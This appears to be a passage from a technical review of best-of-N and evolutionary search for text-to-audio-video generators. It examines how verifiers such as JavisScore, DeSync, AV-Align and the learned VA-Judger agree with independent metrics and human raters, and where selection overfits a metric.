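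Of the three efficient rules, Adaptive Reward Weighting divides the improvement most evenly, but changing its preference weights shifts that division. When a test raised the weight on JavisScore from 0.3 to 0.7, the average improvement in the sound–picture scores rose from about 53% to 76%, while the improvement in the text scores declined slightly but stayed above 25%. Users can therefore adjust the balance, and no single setting is best for every prompt.

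### What evolutionary search cost

Evolutionary search scored higher overall than best-of-N with every combining rule, but on JavisDiT it used more than two and a half times the computation. The ratio was similar on MMDisCo, where evolutionary search took 1,300 network runs and 318 seconds, compared with 500 runs and 123 seconds for best-of-N. Adaptive Reward Weighting added less than half a second.

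With the computation that evolutionary search used, best-of-N could have drawn about 13 candidates from JavisDiT or 26 from MMDisCo. The normal approximation predicts how much selection by each verifier alone would then have gained:

| Generator | Verifier | Best-of-N, measured | EvoSearch, measured | Best-of-N at equal computation, predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JavisDiT | VideoReward | 0.438 | 0.511 | 0.63 |
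| JavisDiT | JavisScore | 0.063 | 0.079 | 0.090 |
| MMDisCo | VideoReward | 0.664 | 0.912 | 0.86 |
| MMDisCo | JavisScore | 0.108 | 0.144 | 0.139 |

On these estimates, plain best-of-13 would have beaten evolutionary search on JavisDiT, and best-of-26 would have come close to it on MMDisCo. These predictions assume normally distributed scores, so they can't replace an actual test. But they leave little reason to credit evolutionary search itself with most of its lead.

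*SMC-ITA* (Zhang, Oshima and colleagues, 2026) studied a neighbouring task, generating soundtracks for existing videos, and did match the computation, using 800 network runs for each search. Its method keeps ten unfinished soundtracks, estimates at set points how each would turn out, then copies promising ones and drops weak ones. Best-of-16 achieved 76% of that method's gain in ImageBind similarity between sound and video, 87% of its gain in predicted timing and 77% of its gain in sound quality. Replacing the method's resampling step with EvoSearch's gave nearly the same results.

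Sound creates a further difficulty for searches that discard unfinished clips. In preliminary experiments, Jung and colleagues found that partly generated clips already indicate how well the final picture will match the text, but synchronisation and the match between text and sound emerge only late. Their evolutionary search scores complete clips, which is accurate but takes a lot of computation. They suggest training a small model to predict the final synchronisation from an early state. Zhang and colleagues instead finish each soundtrack quickly in three coarse steps before scoring it.

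Jung and colleagues also report that both verifiers' scores kept rising as they generated more samples. They used these same scores to select the samples, so the scores would rise even if quality had stopped improving.

### Picture quality and sound quality

Five measures from VBench describe the picture. They rate how well the subject and the background keep their appearance from frame to frame, how smooth the motion is, how attractive the frames look and how free they are of technical faults. The averages under best-of-N were:

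| Selected by | JavisDiT | MMDisCo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No selection | 79.65 | 72.71 |
| VideoReward | 79.99 | 74.26 |
| JavisScore | 79.87 | 73.88 |
| Both, z-scores | 79.97 | 74.63 |
| Both, Adaptive Reward Weighting | 80.00 | 74.70 |

The results give no sign that selection harmed visual quality. On JavisDiT the gain was slight, and Adaptive Reward Weighting scored only 0.01 higher than VideoReward used alone. The aesthetic score improved most, from 46.34 to 47.19, while motion smoothness rose only from 99.05 to 99.08. On MMDisCo all five measures rose, including subject consistency, which went from 85.34 to 88.25.

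Jung and colleagues suggest that JavisScore improves the picture because it penalises clips with mistimed events. Another possibility is that badly distorted pictures resemble nothing in particular, so ImageBind matches them poorly with any sound. A motionless picture would also score high on three of the five VBench measures, so higher scores on those three could partly reflect less movement.

The study has no comparable score for sound quality. Text–audio similarity indicates whether the soundtrack contains the right events, but a hissing or muffled recording of an owl may still match the word "owl". Listeners would notice such faults, but neither the verifiers nor the published measures cover them.

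Zhang and colleagues selected soundtracks with one verifier at a time and with all four together. DeSync is a predicted time offset between sound and picture, so lower is better.

| Selected by | Sound–video match | DeSync | Production quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No selection | 28.37 | 0.494 | 5.72 |
| Text–audio match | 28.79 | 0.511 | 5.75 |
| Sound–video match | 37.24 | 0.491 | 5.74 |
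| Timing | 28.52 | 0.135 | 5.73 |
| Production quality | 28.42 | 0.491 | 6.43 |
| All four | 34.11 | 0.219 | 6.13 |

Selecting for timing or for a match with the video left production quality almost unchanged. If joint generators behave the same way, Jung and colleagues' selected clips sound about as clean as unselected ones. Combining four verifiers kept 57% of the possible gain in production quality, so a sound-quality verifier is worth adding when that quality matters.

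### Successes and failures in individual clips

Selection by text match can miss flaws in a clip, as it did with a prompt for a window view with an owl hooting outside. Naive sampling with JavisDiT produced constant noise without distinct hoots. Selection by VideoReward returned a clip with a bird's wing in the window. Selection by both verifiers returned a clip with a clean view and regular hoots.

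Jung and colleagues call the fault "modality leakage", meaning that a sound described in the prompt appears as an object in the picture. VideoReward compares the picture with the entire prompt, including its descriptions of sound, so it can prefer a clip showing a bird that the user didn't ask to see. This is close to verifier hacking in the strict sense, but it is a single case, and we would need the rejected clips' scores to confirm that the wing decided the choice. Giving VideoReward only the visual part of the prompt might prevent the error.

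Another prompt was for two pigeons behind a black mesh fence. Naive sampling produced three pigeons, and the clip selected by VideoReward had two pigeons but no mesh. The clip selected by both verifiers had two pigeons and the mesh. On MMDisCo, naive sampling produced a chickadee with its head twisted backwards and a set of congas with nobody playing them. Selection with both verifiers gave clips without these faults.

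Another test used prompts rewritten in a chatty style, as fragments, or with spelling mistakes. Naive sampling added an orange bird for a fragmentary prompt and omitted the forest when the prompt said "forst", while selection returned clips with the requested content. These examples illustrate the numerical gains, but the paper doesn't report how often each kind of correction occurred.

Two published examples show faults that remained after selection. In one, a hummingbird fed from a feeder as requested, but its wings passed through the feeder. In the other, a horse moved in the right direction, but the picture flickered. The verifiers measure neither physical plausibility nor steadiness from frame to frame. Selection can improve these qualities only if they happen to accompany a better match with the text or sound, and it can't remove a fault that every candidate has.

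### A stronger generator

JavisDiT and MMDisCo often make gross mistakes, so selection has plenty of room to improve their results. To check whether it also helps a better model, Jung and colleagues applied best-of-N with both verifiers to LTX-2, a strong, openly available generator, using JavisBench-mini. They don't state the number of candidates.

| Score | LTX-2, no selection | LTX-2, selected | Gain | Gain on JavisDiT |
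| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VideoReward | 0.503 | 0.639 | 0.136 | 0.311 |
| VQAScore | 0.908 | 0.915 | 0.007 | 0.033 |
| Text–video | 0.277 | 0.279 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| Text–audio | 0.174 | 0.183 | 0.009 | 0.017 |
| Audio–video | 0.262 | 0.274 | 0.012 | 0.054 |
| AVHScore | 0.253 | 0.267 | 0.014 | 0.052 |
| JavisScore | 0.222 | 0.238 | 0.016 | 0.049 |

Every score rose, but VideoReward rose less than half as much as it did on JavisDiT, and JavisScore rose a third as much. The overall gain was 7.3%, compared with 23.8% on JavisDiT. The gains may be smaller because a stronger model's candidates differ less from one another, which gives selection less to work with. The examples still include visible corrections, such as four birds instead of three and a helicopter that flies in the requested direction.

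JavisScore may also overstate the quality of the clips it selects. Using it to pick the best of five clips raised JavisDiT's JavisScore to 0.224, slightly above the 0.222 of unselected LTX-2 clips. Overstatement is at least as likely an explanation as selection having closed the entire synchronisation gap between JavisDiT, an older model, and the much stronger LTX-2.

### Later studies of synchronisation

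At least two later studies selected clips from joint generators. Both compared synchronisation verifiers one at a time, so readers can see whether a gain on one verifier's measure also appears on the others'.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Time Shifts*, tested LTX-2 in July. Their own verifier learned from people's choices between soundtracks made for the same video. They compared it with JavisScore, DeSync and AV-Align, which matches the onset of sounds with peaks of movement:

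| Selected by | AV-Align | JavisScore | DeSync (lower is better) | Qian and colleagues' verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 0.070 | 0.071 | 1.082 | 0.88 |
| AV-Align | 0.212 | 0.071 | 1.057 | 3.24 |
| JavisScore | 0.073 | 0.163 | 1.028 | 1.74 |
| DeSync | 0.054 | 0.076 | 0.163 | 0.44 |
| Their verifier | 0.144 | 0.093 | 1.034 | 5.06 |

Selecting by DeSync cut the predicted offset by 85%, but the selected clips scored lower than randomly chosen ones on both AV-Align and the human-trained verifier. This is what one would expect from verifier hacking rather than a trade-off, since all four measures are supposed to assess how well sound fits picture. Selecting by JavisScore worked better, slightly improving the AV-Align and DeSync scores and nearly doubling the score from the human-trained verifier.

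Selecting by JavisScore improved DeSync only about 5% as much as selecting by DeSync itself, and vice versa. Zhang and colleagues got a similar result for whole-clip ImageBind similarity and predicted timing in their soundtrack experiments. JavisScore may mainly measure whether a sound belongs with the picture and be much less sensitive to when it occurs, or DeSync may predict timing poorly on generated clips, or both. When Qian and colleagues compared the metrics with human rankings, JavisScore ordered 69% of pairs correctly, DeSync 61% and AV-Align 55%, where guessing gives 50%.

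In *SyncReward*, Guan, Ba and colleagues (October 2026) used a verifier to select the best of 16 clips from LTX-2.3. They trained it on professional ratings of 80,000 generated clips. People and a Gemini model then compared pairs of selected clips for synchronisation only. The preference scores are provisional because most come from comparisons with unselected clips rather than from a full set of pairings.

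| Selected by | Human preference | Gemini preference | DeSync | AV-Align | JavisScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No selection | 32.3 | 48.0 | 0.327 | 0.306 | 0.191 |
| AV-Align | 36.2 | 40.8 | 0.300 | 0.448 | 0.184 |
| Synchformer | 38.9 | 41.2 | 0.125 | 0.293 | 0.192 |
| Qian and colleagues' verifier | 52.6 | 54.2 | 0.267 | 0.292 | 0.197 |
| SyncReward | 63.7 | 71.9 | 0.205 | 0.313 | 0.207 |

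Selecting by Synchformer, the network used to compute DeSync, reduced the predicted offset by more than half, but the human score rose only from 32.3 to 38.9 and the Gemini score fell. Selecting by AV-Align had a similar result. Both scores were much higher with the verifiers trained on human judgements.

The verifier from *Beyond Time Shifts* succeeded even though, in a separate test by Guan and colleagues, it ordered only 51% to 59% of clip pairs as human raters did. That test also compared clips made from different prompts, whereas selection compares only clips made from the same prompt. A verifier can be poor at comparing the synchronisation of a drummer clip with that of a waterfall clip and still pick the best of 16 drummer clips.

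Guan and colleagues didn't test JavisScore as a selector, so their results don't show how it would compare with SyncReward. They also reported no scores for text match or picture quality, which selection by synchronisation alone might neglect. This is worth checking because, in one example from their training experiments, a generator matched a singer's voice to the visible performer better after training on SyncReward but left out the instrument the prompt had requested.

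## Checks with independent metrics and human raters

If selection really improves both text match and synchronisation, scores not used to choose the clips should rise too. Jung and colleagues report that choosing JavisDiT clips by a weighted sum of VideoReward and JavisScore raised the text scores by an average of 23.8% and the sound–picture scores by an average of 22.8%. But each average includes one of the two scores used for selection.

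### What the percentages contain

The effect is largest when VideoReward selects alone. The reported text gain of 25.15% is the average of the gains on four metrics: 91.6% for VideoReward, 4.7% for VQAScore, 2.9% for text–video similarity and 1.4% for text–audio similarity. The average gain on the three metrics not used for selection is about 3%.

VideoReward's scale also has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score wouldn't change which clips are selected, but the gain of 0.438 on JavisDiT would then count as 4.6% instead of 91.6%. The arbitrary zero distorts comparisons between generators too. On MMDisCo, the VideoReward score rose by 0.664, about 1.5 times the gain on JavisDiT, but this counts as only 60% because MMDisCo's clips started further below zero.

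Leaving out both selected scores changes the split for the weighted sum from 23.8% and 22.8% to 5.7% and 21.7%. The next table gives the average gain over the five scores that neither verifier supplies, under best-of-N:

| Generator | Selected by | Reported overall gain | Gain in the other five scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JavisDiT | VideoReward | 15.2% | 2.6% |
| JavisDiT | JavisScore | 18.3% | 17.2% |
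| JavisDiT | Both, weighted sum | 23.3% | 12.1% |
| MMDisCo | VideoReward | 14.7% | 6.6% |
| MMDisCo | JavisScore | 31.5% | 28.7% |
| MMDisCo | Both, weighted sum | 27.7% | 19.9% |

On JavisDiT, the combination ranks first on the reported average, but JavisScore alone ranks first over the other five scores. Using only those five scores also removes Adaptive Reward Weighting's narrow lead over the other combining rules. Z-scores then gain 15.1%, Adaptive Reward Weighting 14.2%, min–max 12.9%, average rank 12.3% and the weighted sum 12.1%.

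The rules' JavisScores follow the same order, which suggests that the corrected average has its own bias. Three of its five scores involve sound and start from low values, so the same absolute rise is a larger percentage increase for them. VQAScore is a probability that starts at 0.852, so it can't rise by more than 17%.

A fairer comparison takes each score separately and asks how much of the best single-verifier gain the combination kept. For Adaptive Reward Weighting, the shares are:

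| Score not used for selection | JavisDiT | MMDisCo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VQAScore | 83% | 82% |
| Text–video similarity | 75% | 94% |
| Text–audio similarity | 81% | 81% |
| Audio–video similarity | 77% | 75% |
| AVHScore | 78% | 73% |

The text–video figures are rough because the gains behind them are only 0.008 and 0.016, but every share is above the 71% that each of two uncorrelated scores would keep if both had equal influence. The balance therefore also holds on scores that weren't used for selection, although the paper's percentages show this poorly. The less independent these scores are of the two verifiers, the weaker the evidence that quality improved as evenly as the scores did.

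### One network behind most of the scores

JavisScore and four of the five remaining scores rely on ImageBind. An error in ImageBind that favours a clip during selection can also raise the scores meant to check the selection, so audio–video similarity and AVHScore would rise even if much of the gain in JavisScore were false.

Sharma and Tapadiya (2026), in *What Do Audio-Visual Synchronization Metrics Actually Measure?*, found a correlation of 0.93 between JavisScore and plain ImageBind similarity on real clips. The correlation is high because of how JavisScore works. According to *3MDiT* (2025), a paper on another joint generator, JavisScore cuts a clip into overlapping windows, compares the frames in each window with that window's sound, and averages the lowest similarities.

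Sharma and Tapadiya used two-second windows that start half a second apart and averaged the scores of the worst 40%. A four-second JavisDiT clip then has five windows, and the two worst are averaged. A two-second MMDisCo clip has only one window. If Jung and colleagues used the same settings, JavisScore on MMDisCo was practically a whole-clip similarity, which would explain why it and AVHScore ranked those clips almost identically.

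*JavisDiT* (2025), which introduced both the generator and JavisScore, also uses ImageBind's text encoder to guide generation by estimating where and when the events in a prompt should occur. A distinction that ImageBind misses may therefore be absent from both this guidance and the scores.

VQAScore is the only one of the five that doesn't use ImageBind. On JavisDiT it rose by 4.3% under the weighted sum, nearly as much as the 4.7% under VideoReward alone. But it is an imperfect check on VideoReward, because a prompt's description of sounds could distort both scores, and the stray wing in the owl clip might raise both. None of the seven scores measures the match between sound and picture independently of ImageBind.

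A replacement metric would have to be sensitive as well as independent. *JavisDiT++* (2026), which describes a successor to JavisDiT, drops a score called CAVP from its evaluation because the values stay between 0.798 and 0.801 and don't capture differences in semantic consistency. If such a score stayed the same after selection, that would not be evidence that selection was harmless.

### The AV-Align test

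Jung and colleagues did try one synchronisation metric that has nothing to do with ImageBind. AV-Align detects the moments when sound energy peaks and the moments when movement peaks, then measures their overlap:

AV-Align = |P_a ∩ P_v| / |P_a ∪ P_v|

where P_a is the set of frames with a sound peak and P_v the set with a motion peak. If the sound peaks in frames 10, 30 and 50 and the movement in frames 10, 30 and 70, two of the four distinct frames match and the score is 0.5.

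The test used MMDisCo with best-of-N and paired each synchronisation verifier with VideoReward:

| Selected by | AV-Align | JavisScore | VideoReward | VQAScore | Audio–video similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No selection | 0.547 | 0.160 | −1.104 | 0.597 | 0.189 |
| VideoReward + AV-Align | 0.733 | 0.166 | −0.672 | 0.638 | 0.196 |
| VideoReward + JavisScore | 0.559 | 0.240 | −0.591 | 0.653 | 0.264 |

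Selecting with either verifier raised that verifier's own score a lot and the other's hardly at all. Jung and colleagues conclude that JavisScore is more informative and AV-Align is too narrow, because selecting with JavisScore improved many scores while selecting with AV-Align improved mainly AV-Align. But most of the scores that rose with JavisScore come from ImageBind, so its gains look broad partly because of the metrics the study used.

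The two metrics may also measure different things. AV-Align uses only the timing of peaks, so it would give a full score to a video of a barking dog with drumbeats in place of the barks, as long as the timing matched. JavisScore mainly compares content. Qian and colleagues' experiment with LTX-2 fits this explanation, because selecting by either metric again left the other's score almost unchanged.

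AV-Align could also be close to random when it compares similar clips. Selecting with VideoReward alone raised JavisScore to 0.176, and adding AV-Align lowered it to 0.166. The pair kept 65% of the gain in VideoReward's own score that VideoReward achieved alone, and 60% of the accompanying gain in VQAScore. A random number generator with equal influence in place of AV-Align would have kept about 71% of each gain.

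Sharma and Tapadiya found direct evidence of this weakness when they scored clips with both the official AV-Align program and their own implementation. The two rankings had a Kendall's τ of only 0.11. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently, so 1 means full agreement and 0 is expected by chance. *JavisDiT* reports that AV-Align is also inaccurate when a scene has several sources of sound. AV-Align has little visual evidence to use when the source is not visible, as with an owl outside the frame.

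The rise in AV-Align score from 0.547 to 0.559 is therefore weak evidence about whether selecting with JavisScore improved timing. The rise is 6% of the gain from selecting with AV-Align itself, and some of it may come from VideoReward, for which the paper gives no separate AV-Align score. However, AV-Align is noisy enough that a real improvement could easily have failed to show up in the score.

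### What synchronisation metrics respond to

Judging such results requires knowing which faults each metric detects. Sharma and Tapadiya took 75 real clips with well-matched sound and damaged each soundtrack by increasing amounts. They delayed it, changed its speed, shuffled pieces of it or muted parts of it. A good metric's score should fall steadily as the damage grows, which would give a τ of 1.

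| Metric | Delay | Speed | Shuffling | Muting | Agreement with PEAVS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AV-Align | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| ImageBind similarity | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| JavisScore | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Synchformer | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.07 |

The last column gives PEAVS scores, which are used as a substitute for human ratings. In *PEAVS*, Goncalves, Mathur and colleagues (2024) collected viewers' ratings of more than 100 hours of clips with nine kinds of synchronisation error and trained a model to predict those ratings. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings for sets of clips but only 0.54 for single clips, which are what selection has to compare. Sharma and Tapadiya caution that PEAVS is also a learned model and may share biases with the ImageBind metrics.

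JavisScore responded much more to missing sound than to late sound. It ordered about 70% of pairs of delays correctly (τ = 0.39), compared with 86% for muting. So when selection raises JavisScore, the most likely improvement is that the soundtrack contains the right sound at all, as with the hoots in the selected owl clip. Better timing may also contribute, but JavisScore alone isn't enough to show that.

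Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) explain in *AVBench* that general-purpose embeddings such as ImageBind's tend to miss small inconsistencies when the overall themes match, because their training rewards broad agreement in meaning. They instead fine-tuned a multimodal language model on 100,000 matched and mismatched examples, including soundtracks shifted by as little as 0.2 seconds. The model answers whether sound and picture match, and the score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Yang and colleagues suggest that this score could serve as a reward for training generators, but the mismatched examples were made by damaging real clips and may not resemble the faults that generators produce.

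The same reservation applies to Synchformer. It was by far the best at detecting delays, but when Guan and colleagues used it to select generated clips, it did little to increase people's preference for the selected clips. Detecting a known delay in a real recording is easier than choosing among generated clips, where a sound may have no clear onset or no visible cause.

Scoring clips with Synchformer can also leave a loophole. The network assigns a probability to each possible offset, and Sharma and Tapadiya score a clip by how close the average offset is to zero. If the network gives equal probability to the sound being a second early and a second late, the average is zero and the clip gets the best possible score. Two other ways of computing the score, in which early and late offsets don't cancel, gave similar results on damaged clips, so the loophole hardly matters on average. However,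 selecting for the highest score would pick such clips more often.

A large error can do more harm when it raises a clip's score than when it lowers it. For one real clip, Synchformer's score was six standard deviations below its average, indicating a severe offset, while PEAVS and the other three metrics all indicated good synchronisation. When selecting among several clips, that error would rule out one good candidate, whereas a falsely high score could determine which clip is selected.

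Sharma and Tapadiya also combined the four metrics, fitting weights to predict PEAVS and testing the result on clips left out of the fitting. The combination reached a τ of at most 0.12, below the 0.20 of ImageBind or JavisScore alone. With only 75 clips, this result doesn't rule out a better combination, but fitting weights is not an easy fix when most of the metrics contain little of the relevant information.

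Human judgements support JavisScore more than the PEAVS column does. *JavisDiT* released 3,000 human-annotated samples and, according to Sharma and Tapadiya, showed that JavisScore was more accurate on them than AV-Align. Qian and colleagues also found that JavisScore agreed with human rankings better than AV-Align or DeSync (the offset that Synchformer predicts), even though they were promoting a competing verifier.

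### People comparing selected clips

The most useful check in Jung and colleagues' study is a small viewing test, because human judgement doesn't depend on ImageBind. Sixteen participants each evaluated 20 sets of clips, comparing naive sampling, selection by VideoReward alone, and selection by VideoReward and JavisScore together. They judged text consistency, audio–video alignment and overall quality.

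The combination had a higher win rate than both alternatives on all three questions. The paper gives the rates only in a chart and calls the advantage over VideoReward in overall quality significant, without reporting a statistical test. If each set produced one judgement per participant, there were 320 judgements per question. A rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points if the judgements were independent. If everyone saw the same 20 sets, the error could be as large as 11 points, because the result would depend heavily on the choice of prompts.

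Although the test is small, it gives some evidence of whether people notice the improvement that JavisScore rewards, which the automatic scores can't. Selection by VideoReward left the match between sound and picture almost unchanged, so a preference for the combination on that question suggests that people did notice. The gain in JavisScore is therefore unlikely to come entirely from ImageBind's errors.

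The test leaves out selection by JavisScore alone, which comes closest to the combination on the corrected figures. Participants may therefore have preferred the combination because it used JavisScore rather than because it used two verifiers. JavisScore alone would probably do worse on text consistency, since its gain in VQAScore was much smaller. But its clips had the best match between sound and picture by every automatic score, and participants were not asked which clips they liked better overall. The test also did not include another combining rule, so it provides no human evidence that Adaptive Reward Weighting is better than a weighted sum or z-scores.

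Guan and colleagues' viewing test did compare verifiers one at a time, but its raters judged only synchronisation. Neither study shows how much text match people would give up for better sound, a trade-off that the weights in a combining rule have to reflect.

### A judge trained on whole clips

*VA-Judger* tries to learn that trade-off from people. Its judge receives the prompt and two complete clips with sound, and predicts which clip a person would prefer instead of adding separate scores.

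Its prompts come from about 10,000 real clips, including dialogue, music, films and talks. A language model described each clip, another rewrote the description as a prompt, and about 9,000 prompts remained after filtering. The main training set has 9,146 comparisons, each between two clips made by the same generator from the same prompt with different random seeds. Best-of-N selection involves this same choice. Annotators picked the better clip in each pair and named the qualities that decided it.

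Training began with 4,390 easier pairs, mostly from generators of clearly different quality, with answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini agreed with people on 80% of easy pairs in a pilot test but on only 60% of hard ones. For the hard pairs, the researchers therefore kept 4,436 of Gemini's explanations that matched both the human choice and the reasons given for it. A final stage of reinforcement learning used the reward

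R = ½ · (r_answer + r_reasons)

where r_answer is 1 if the judge chose the same clip as the annotator and 0 otherwise, and r_reasons is the share of the annotator's named qualities on which the judge scored that clip higher. This discourages the judge from reaching the right choice with scores that contradict it.

The paper then tested the judge and a range of existing metrics on 1,150 new pairs. VideoAlign is the model that supplies VideoReward's text score, but here it contributed its overall score. The first column covers 250 pairs that, like the hard training pairs, had only small differences in quality:

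| Judge or metric | Agreement on close pairs | Agreement on all pairs | Implied correlation, close pairs | Predicted gain, best-of-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VideoAlign | 53.2% | 54.3% | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| JavisScore | 55.6% | 57.0% | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| ImageBind, audio–video | 58.8% | 58.1% | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Seven metrics, z-scores | 58.0% | 58.7% | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| *VA-Judger* | 66.0% | 68.4% | 0.48 | 0.56 |

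The last two columns translate agreement into what selection could achieve. If a score and people's preferences are jointly normal with correlation ρ, they order a pair the same way with probability

½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

and best-of-5 raises preference by 1.163ρ standard deviations. On this estimate, the learned judge would produce nearly three times the improvement of JavisScore. The figures are rough, because an agreement rate from 250 pairs has a standard error of about three points. They also treat each human choice as exact. The paper doesn't report how often two annotators agreed, so the highest agreement that any judge could reach is unknown, and all the true correlations may be higher.

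Combining seven metrics by z-scores barely improved on the best single metric. The mixture weights all seven equally, including an audio-quality score that agreed with people on exactly half of the close pairs. This result suggests that verifiers shouldn't be added indiscriminately, but it isn't a test of VideoReward and JavisScore as a pair. JavisScore's low figure should also be interpreted cautiously, because annotators chose the better clip overall, and a metric can measure synchronisation well while predicting that choice badly.

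The learned judge's advantage was smaller on 500 pairs made by commercial generators it wasn't trained on, such as Veo 3.1 and Sora 2. It agreed with people on 63.4% of these pairs. The paper's appendix lists 66.2% for CLAP, which compares only the sound with the text, although the paper says the judge also outperforms the metrics on unfamiliar generators. The difference is within sampling error. CLAP scored only 52.0% on the close pairs, so its success here may reflect differences between those particular generators.

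### When training rewards separate metrics

*VA-Judger* also offers evidence that training on separate metrics encourages hacking. It compares the original LTX-2 with two further-trained versions. One learned from the new judge, and the other, called OmniNFT, learned from a mixture of separate metrics for picture, sound, text–audio match and DeSync. Twenty adults chose the best of three clips for each of 200 prompts.

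| Version | Chosen by people | DeSync (lower is better) | AV-Align | JavisScore | Text–video similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original LTX-2 | 10.1% | 0.430 | 0.192 | 0.074 | 0.355 |
| Trained on separate metrics | 27.6% | 0.226 | 0.208 | 0.122 | 0.336 |
| Trained on the new judge | 62.3% | 0.592 | 0.228 | 0.230 | 0.376 |

People's preference for the new judge's version is far too large to be due to chance. The paper attributes OmniNFT's low DeSync to direct optimisation of that metric and calls it consistent with reward hacking. That is possible, but there also seems to be some real improvement. AV-Align and JavisScore rose too, though neither was part of the reward, and people chose OmniNFT's clips more than twice as often as the original's. The fall in text–video similarity looks more like a trade-off than reward hacking. The separate metrics therefore seem to have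 been a worse guide than the new judge, but to have improved more than their own scores.

OmniNFT's optimisation also can't explain why training on the new judge made the predicted offset in the DeSync column worse than in the original model, from 0.430 to 0.592. DeSync may be unreliable on these clips, or the judge may be insensitive to small delays, so that training on it improved the content of the sound but made the timing worse. Synchformer's strong results on artificially delayed clips make the second possibility hard to dismiss. The viewing test can't show which is right, because participants gave only an overall choice.

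### The learned judge as a verifier

A judge trained on human preferences is still a verifier, and selection will favour the clips it overrates. The judge chose differently from people on about a third of close pairs.

Using a single judge doesn't avoid the problem of weighting either. *VA-Judger* scores each clip from 1 to 10 on match with the prompt, consistency of sound and picture, audio quality, video quality, and completeness. It then adds the five scores and picks the clip with the higher total, so a clip with distorted speech can still win if its picture scores high enough. Training on human choices may have adjusted the scores to make the totals sensible, but a user who cares mainly about synchronisation has no reason to want the average annotator's weighting.

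The written explanations make the judge easier to inspect, but its reasons may still be unsound. In the paper's example, the judge marks down the winning clip because its voiceover uses "a real-name actress", which a listener can't normally tell from an unseen speaker's voice. The training reward depends on the order of the scores for the qualities that annotators named, not on whether the explanations are true.

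Comparing clips in pairs also takes a lot of compute. To score eight candidates during training, the judge compared all 28 pairs and averaged each clip's scores over its seven comparisons. Ten candidates would need 45 comparisons by a 30-billion-parameter model, while VideoReward can score ten clips in just over a second. A knockout tournament would need only nine comparisons, but one mistaken judgement could eliminate the best clip.

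The paper used its judge to train a generator, not to select outputs from a fixed one. In a direct test of selection, the judge would choose from increasingly large sets of clips from the same model, and people who hadn't labelled its training data would rate the selected clips. If the judge's scores kept rising after people stopped preferring its selections, it would have the same fault as the metrics it was meant to replace.
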